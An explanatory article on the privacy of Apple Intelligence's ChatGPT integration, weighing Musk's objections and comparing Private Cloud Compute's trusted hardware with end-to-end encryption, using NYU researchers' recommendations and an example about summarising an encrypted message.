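Musk had his own reasons to dislike the deal. He co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and was suing it when the deal was announced, and his company xAI makes a rival chatbot, Grok. xAI says it "sought an integration" with Apple Intelligence and that Apple refused, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025, alleging that they had monopolised the chatbot market. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

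Musk's stake in xAI is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false. If Apple had chosen Grok instead of ChatGPT, it would have had the same difficulty finding out what xAI did with the requests.

Musk does not appear to have carried out the ban, even after Apple released the integration. Some journalists had doubted from the start that he would. Axios' *Musk threatens to ban employees from using iPhones* (2024) pointed out that he often doesn't follow through on his threats, and 404 Media mocked the roughly 100 articles published within 18 hours about something that probably wouldn't happen.

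### Access to the operating system

Musk did not explain in his post what he meant by "at the OS level". If he meant that OpenAI would have standing access to the files and messages on an iPhone, Apple's documentation contradicts him. Apple's own software decides when to offer ChatGPT, and OpenAI receives one request at a time, with any attachments and a few details about the device. The Independent thought Musk had misunderstood the partnership. iMore reported that a proposed Community Note, a correction that X users can attach to a post, pointed out that Apple needed the user's explicit permission before sending anything to OpenAI.

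A more reasonable version of the claim is that employees can easily send company text to OpenAI, because Apple built ChatGPT into features that work across the whole system. Security specialists interviewed for TechTarget's *Security pros grade Apple Intelligence data privacy measures* expected some businesses to balk at this. But Apple had already said organisations would be able to turn ChatGPT off on their devices. Weldon Dodd of Kandji, which sells software for managing Apple devices, called this exactly the kind of assurance corporate customers need.

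Musk's companies could therefore have blocked the extension on the devices they managed without banning the devices. Taking visitors' iPhones would have done little to keep company secrets from OpenAI, since a visitor with an Android phone could still open the ChatGPT app.

### What Apple can know about OpenAI

Musk had a much stronger case when he wrote that Apple has "no clue" what OpenAI does with the data, because an iPhone can check a PCC node but not OpenAI's servers. The phrase is still an exaggeration. Apple controls what it sends and knows what the contract requires, though the public doesn't know whether Apple may inspect OpenAI's systems.

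Musk's argument for this claim was poor. He called it "patently absurd" that a company unable to make its own AI could ensure that OpenAI protected people's privacy. But Apple had announced its own models that same day, including the one in PCC. Building a good model also has little to do with checking whether a supplier deletes its records, so a much stronger AI company than Apple would have had the same problem.

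Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, replied to Musk a day later and disagreed with his description of the integration as "creepy spyware" (Kopytoff, 2024, *OpenAI's Mira Murati fires back at Elon Musk*). She said that OpenAI cared deeply about its users' privacy and was trying to be as transparent as possible, and that the biggest risk was people misunderstanding the technology. Her reply is a fair answer to "spyware", which suggests secret collection, but it doesn't help with verification, because users would still have to trust the company whose conduct is in doubt.

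The independent specialists were more enthusiastic, but mostly about PCC. Alex Stamos of the security firm SentinelOne told TechTarget that it was "about the best you can do" for processing requests in the cloud without giving Apple access to the data. He had read about such designs in papers but had never seen one in production. This praise does not apply to OpenAI's servers. Matt Vlasach of Jamf, which also sells device management software, said businesses would be sceptical even of Apple's promise to retain nothing. He thought Apple's plan to let outsiders audit PCC should ease those doubts. Neither Apple nor OpenAI has announced a similar plan for ChatGPT requests.

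The charge of betrayal is the weakest part of Musk's attack, because Apple discloses the transfer and by default asks first. Apple also wrote in its announcement that ChatGPT's data policies would apply to anyone who connected an account. It was less careful in the keynote, where, according to MacRumors' *Elon Musk Threatens to Ban Apple Devices Over ChatGPT Integration* (2024), Apple's Craig Federighi emphasised that OpenAI would not log or store the data it received. At most, this is true for people who have not signed in.

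Musk made a better point when he wrote that "nobody actually reads the terms and conditions". Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, cite research that very few people read privacy policies, and that reading them for every app they use would take hundreds of hours a year. Siri's prompt partly avoids this problem because it shows users who haven't read any terms that a question is going to ChatGPT. But they would have to read the terms to learn that signing in replaces Apple's strict limits with OpenAI's ordinary policies. A subscriber who signs in and assumes Apple's limits still apply has some reason to feel misled, though Musk's phrase "selling you down the river" is far too strong even then.

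### Three meanings of "end-to-end"

Apple announced PCC and the ChatGPT integration on the same day, which made it easy to assume that PCC's protections also covered requests sent to ChatGPT. "End-to-end" adds to the confusion because people use it to mean at least three different things.

In messaging, end-to-end encryption means that only the sender and the intended recipients can read the content. The full definition is stricter than many users probably realise. Knodel and colleagues explain that nobody else may learn anything about the content, including which letter a message begins with or whether it contains a certain word. Formally, an attacker with realistic computing power who knows a message's length must not be able to guess any function of its content noticeably better than by chance.

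Apple does not claim that PCC is end-to-end encrypted. In its 2024 overview, Apple gives iMessage as an example of an end-to-end encrypted service and explains that such designs protect privacy partly by preventing the service from computing on users' data. PCC exists to do that computing, so for PCC "complete end-to-end encryption is not an option".

A few paragraphs later, however, Apple writes that PCC provides "end-to-end encryption from the user's device to the validated PCC nodes", so one of the "ends" is a server in a data centre. This is technically accurate, and it is fair when someone simply asks an assistant a question. Knodel and colleagues don't count the company that runs an assistant as a third party to questions that users ask it directly. But readers who know the term from WhatsApp will probably think Apple is promising more than it is.

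In its broadest sense, "end-to-end" privacy means that the whole product is private from start to finish. Apple comes closest to claiming this when it refers to the "end-to-end security and privacy guarantees of Private Cloud Compute". "End-to-end" seems to mean little more than "complete" there, and the claim covers only PCC. Apple does not appear to have made that claim about Apple Intelligence as a whole.

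Some press coverage went further. In the article on Murati's reply, Kopytoff wrote that Apple had said it "won't share user data with OpenAI", although the deal lets Apple share that data when the user agrees. TechTarget wrote that Apple Intelligence's architecture stores nothing outside the device, and only later in the article discussed ChatGPT, which can save account holders' requests.

### Why trusted hardware differs from encryption

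Knodel and colleagues, most of them at New York University, examined what happens when AI features process content from end-to-end encrypted apps. They treat PCC as a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that is meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. They compare it to a lockbox holding a program that takes an input and returns a result. Nobody outside should be able to watch the program run or alter it. If the user encrypts the input with a key that only the box can use, and the box encrypts the result, the machine's owner can read neither.

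A lockbox has a similar goal to encryption but can fail for different reasons. Encryption relies on a mathematical problem being too hard for an attacker to solve, and on correct software and secure devices at both ends. A lockbox relies on the design of a chip, on everyone who made, shipped and installed it, and usually on the manufacturer to vouch that it is genuine. Knodel and colleagues therefore call the two kinds of security "incomparable". In March 2025, they also argued that widely used encryption had held up through decades of scrutiny, while researchers kept finding flaws in trusted hardware. Some attacks on this hardware recover secrets from side effects of computation, such as traces in memory caches that several programs share, and there is no known way to rule out all such attacks.

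When a phone sends a chat message to PCC, the message's privacy still depends on the security of the phones and the messaging app, and now also on that of the PCC node's chip, software and supply chain.

End-to-end encrypted apps also require trust, because an app could secretly send readable copies of every message to its maker. Knodel and colleagues accept this, but argue that experts watch popular apps closely and would probably notice. Apple makes much the same argument for publishing PCC's software. The gap between PCC and end-to-end encryption may therefore be smaller in practice than the definitions suggest, though it is still real, because researchers can take apart a phone they own but not a server in Apple's data centre.

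In theory, fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need for a lockbox, because it lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. However, Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate from Zama, a company that works on the technique, that running an average-sized language model this way would cost about $5,000 per word.

They make four recommendations:

- **Training:** developers should not use end-to-end encrypted content to train models that other people can use.
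- **Processing:** AI features should run on the user's device where possible. Otherwise, no third party should be able to see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the content should serve only that user's requests.
- **Disclosure:** a messaging service should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses the content of any conversation by default.
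- **Consent:** AI features in encrypted apps should generally be off until the user turns them on.

The researchers then applied these rules to Apple Intelligence, as Apple documented it in early 2025:

| Recommendation | Models on the device | PCC | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Met | Met | Met without an account, but not for signed-in users who leave training on |
| Processing | Met | Not met, because trusted hardware is not end-to-end encryption | Not met, because OpenAI can use the content |
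| Disclosure | Apple may advertise these features as end-to-end encrypted | Apple must state the limits prominently | Apple must state who receives the content and how they may use it |
| Consent | Not met since iOS 18.3, which turned Apple Intelligence on by default | Not met, for the same reason | Met, because the extension is off by default |

They were fairly positive overall. They wrote that many parts of Apple's system showed how to add AI while preserving encryption, and that trusted hardware was a substantial improvement over letting a server process readable text without it. Apple's overview supports their finding about processing in PCC.

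The result on consent is more debatable, because ChatGPT passes and PCC fails even though PCC protects the content far better. Apple could again argue that users have little to approve when nobody can read their data. Knodel and colleagues would answer that users who do nothing should keep the encryption they already had, and that PCC replaces it with a different kind of protection. They also want Apple to inform people who have turned Apple Intelligence off, because those people write to others who have left it on.

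### One message from an encrypted chat

Suppose Priya sends her colleague Tom a long encrypted message saying that she is about to resign. Tom's phone decrypts it, and he wants a summary.

If a model on his phone writes the summary, Priya's text stays on the phone she sent it to. Nobody outside the chat learns anything, so the encryption still meets the strict definition.

Tom might instead select the text and use the summary command in Writing Tools, which relied on PCC when Dittmar and colleagues tested it. His phone then encrypts the text again, this time for PCC, where a node decrypts it. Even if PCC works as designed, the message has left the chat, and a machine that Priya never wrote to has processed it. She gets no notice, and Tom may not realise it has happened either. Her settings can't prevent it because they don't control Tom's phone.

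If Tom gives the text to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives Priya's plan in readable form. Whether OpenAI may keep it depends largely on whether Tom has signed in. If he dictates his reply to Siri, Apple could unexpectedly receive that text too. Magid found that Apple's older Siri servers received the text of dictated WhatsApp messages.

Knodel and colleagues also rank apps on a five-step scale, from strict end-to-end encryption to none. They put Signal and WhatsApp on the second step because conveniences such as link previews reveal a little content. An AI feature that sends messages to trusted hardware would move such an app down to the third step, alongside the video-calling service Zoom, if users could turn it off for the whole app. If they could turn it off only for individual chats, the app would drop to the fourth.

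The best reply to these objections is that Tom can already read the message. He could show his phone to a friend or paste the text into ChatGPT's website, and no encryption could stop him. Knodel and colleagues agree that this would not violate end-to-end encryption, but they see two differences when the AI is built in. First, the provider of an encrypted app has promised not to gain access to the messages, and Tom doesn't break that promise by pasting one. Second, a built-in feature makes sharing routine, so it affects many conversations instead of one.

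The reply works quite well for the ChatGPT extension. With the default settings, Tom has either asked for ChatGPT by name or approved the request, so his choice is much like pasting the text into a website. It works less well for PCC, where Tom asked only for a summary and may have assumed his phone would write it. But if Priya's main concern is who can read her message, she is much better off when Tom uses PCC.

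Knodel and colleagues list group consent among the things developers should consider, but don't explain how it would work. Asking everyone in a chat for permission each time one member wanted to summarise it would be tiresome, and people would soon approve the requests without thinking. App developers may be able to do more. According to the researchers, Siri and Apple Intelligence can use an app's content only if its developer has added support for them, and access is then on until the user turns it off. The maker of an encrypted app could leave that support out, or ship it turned off. Tom could still copy Priya's message into ChatGPT himself.
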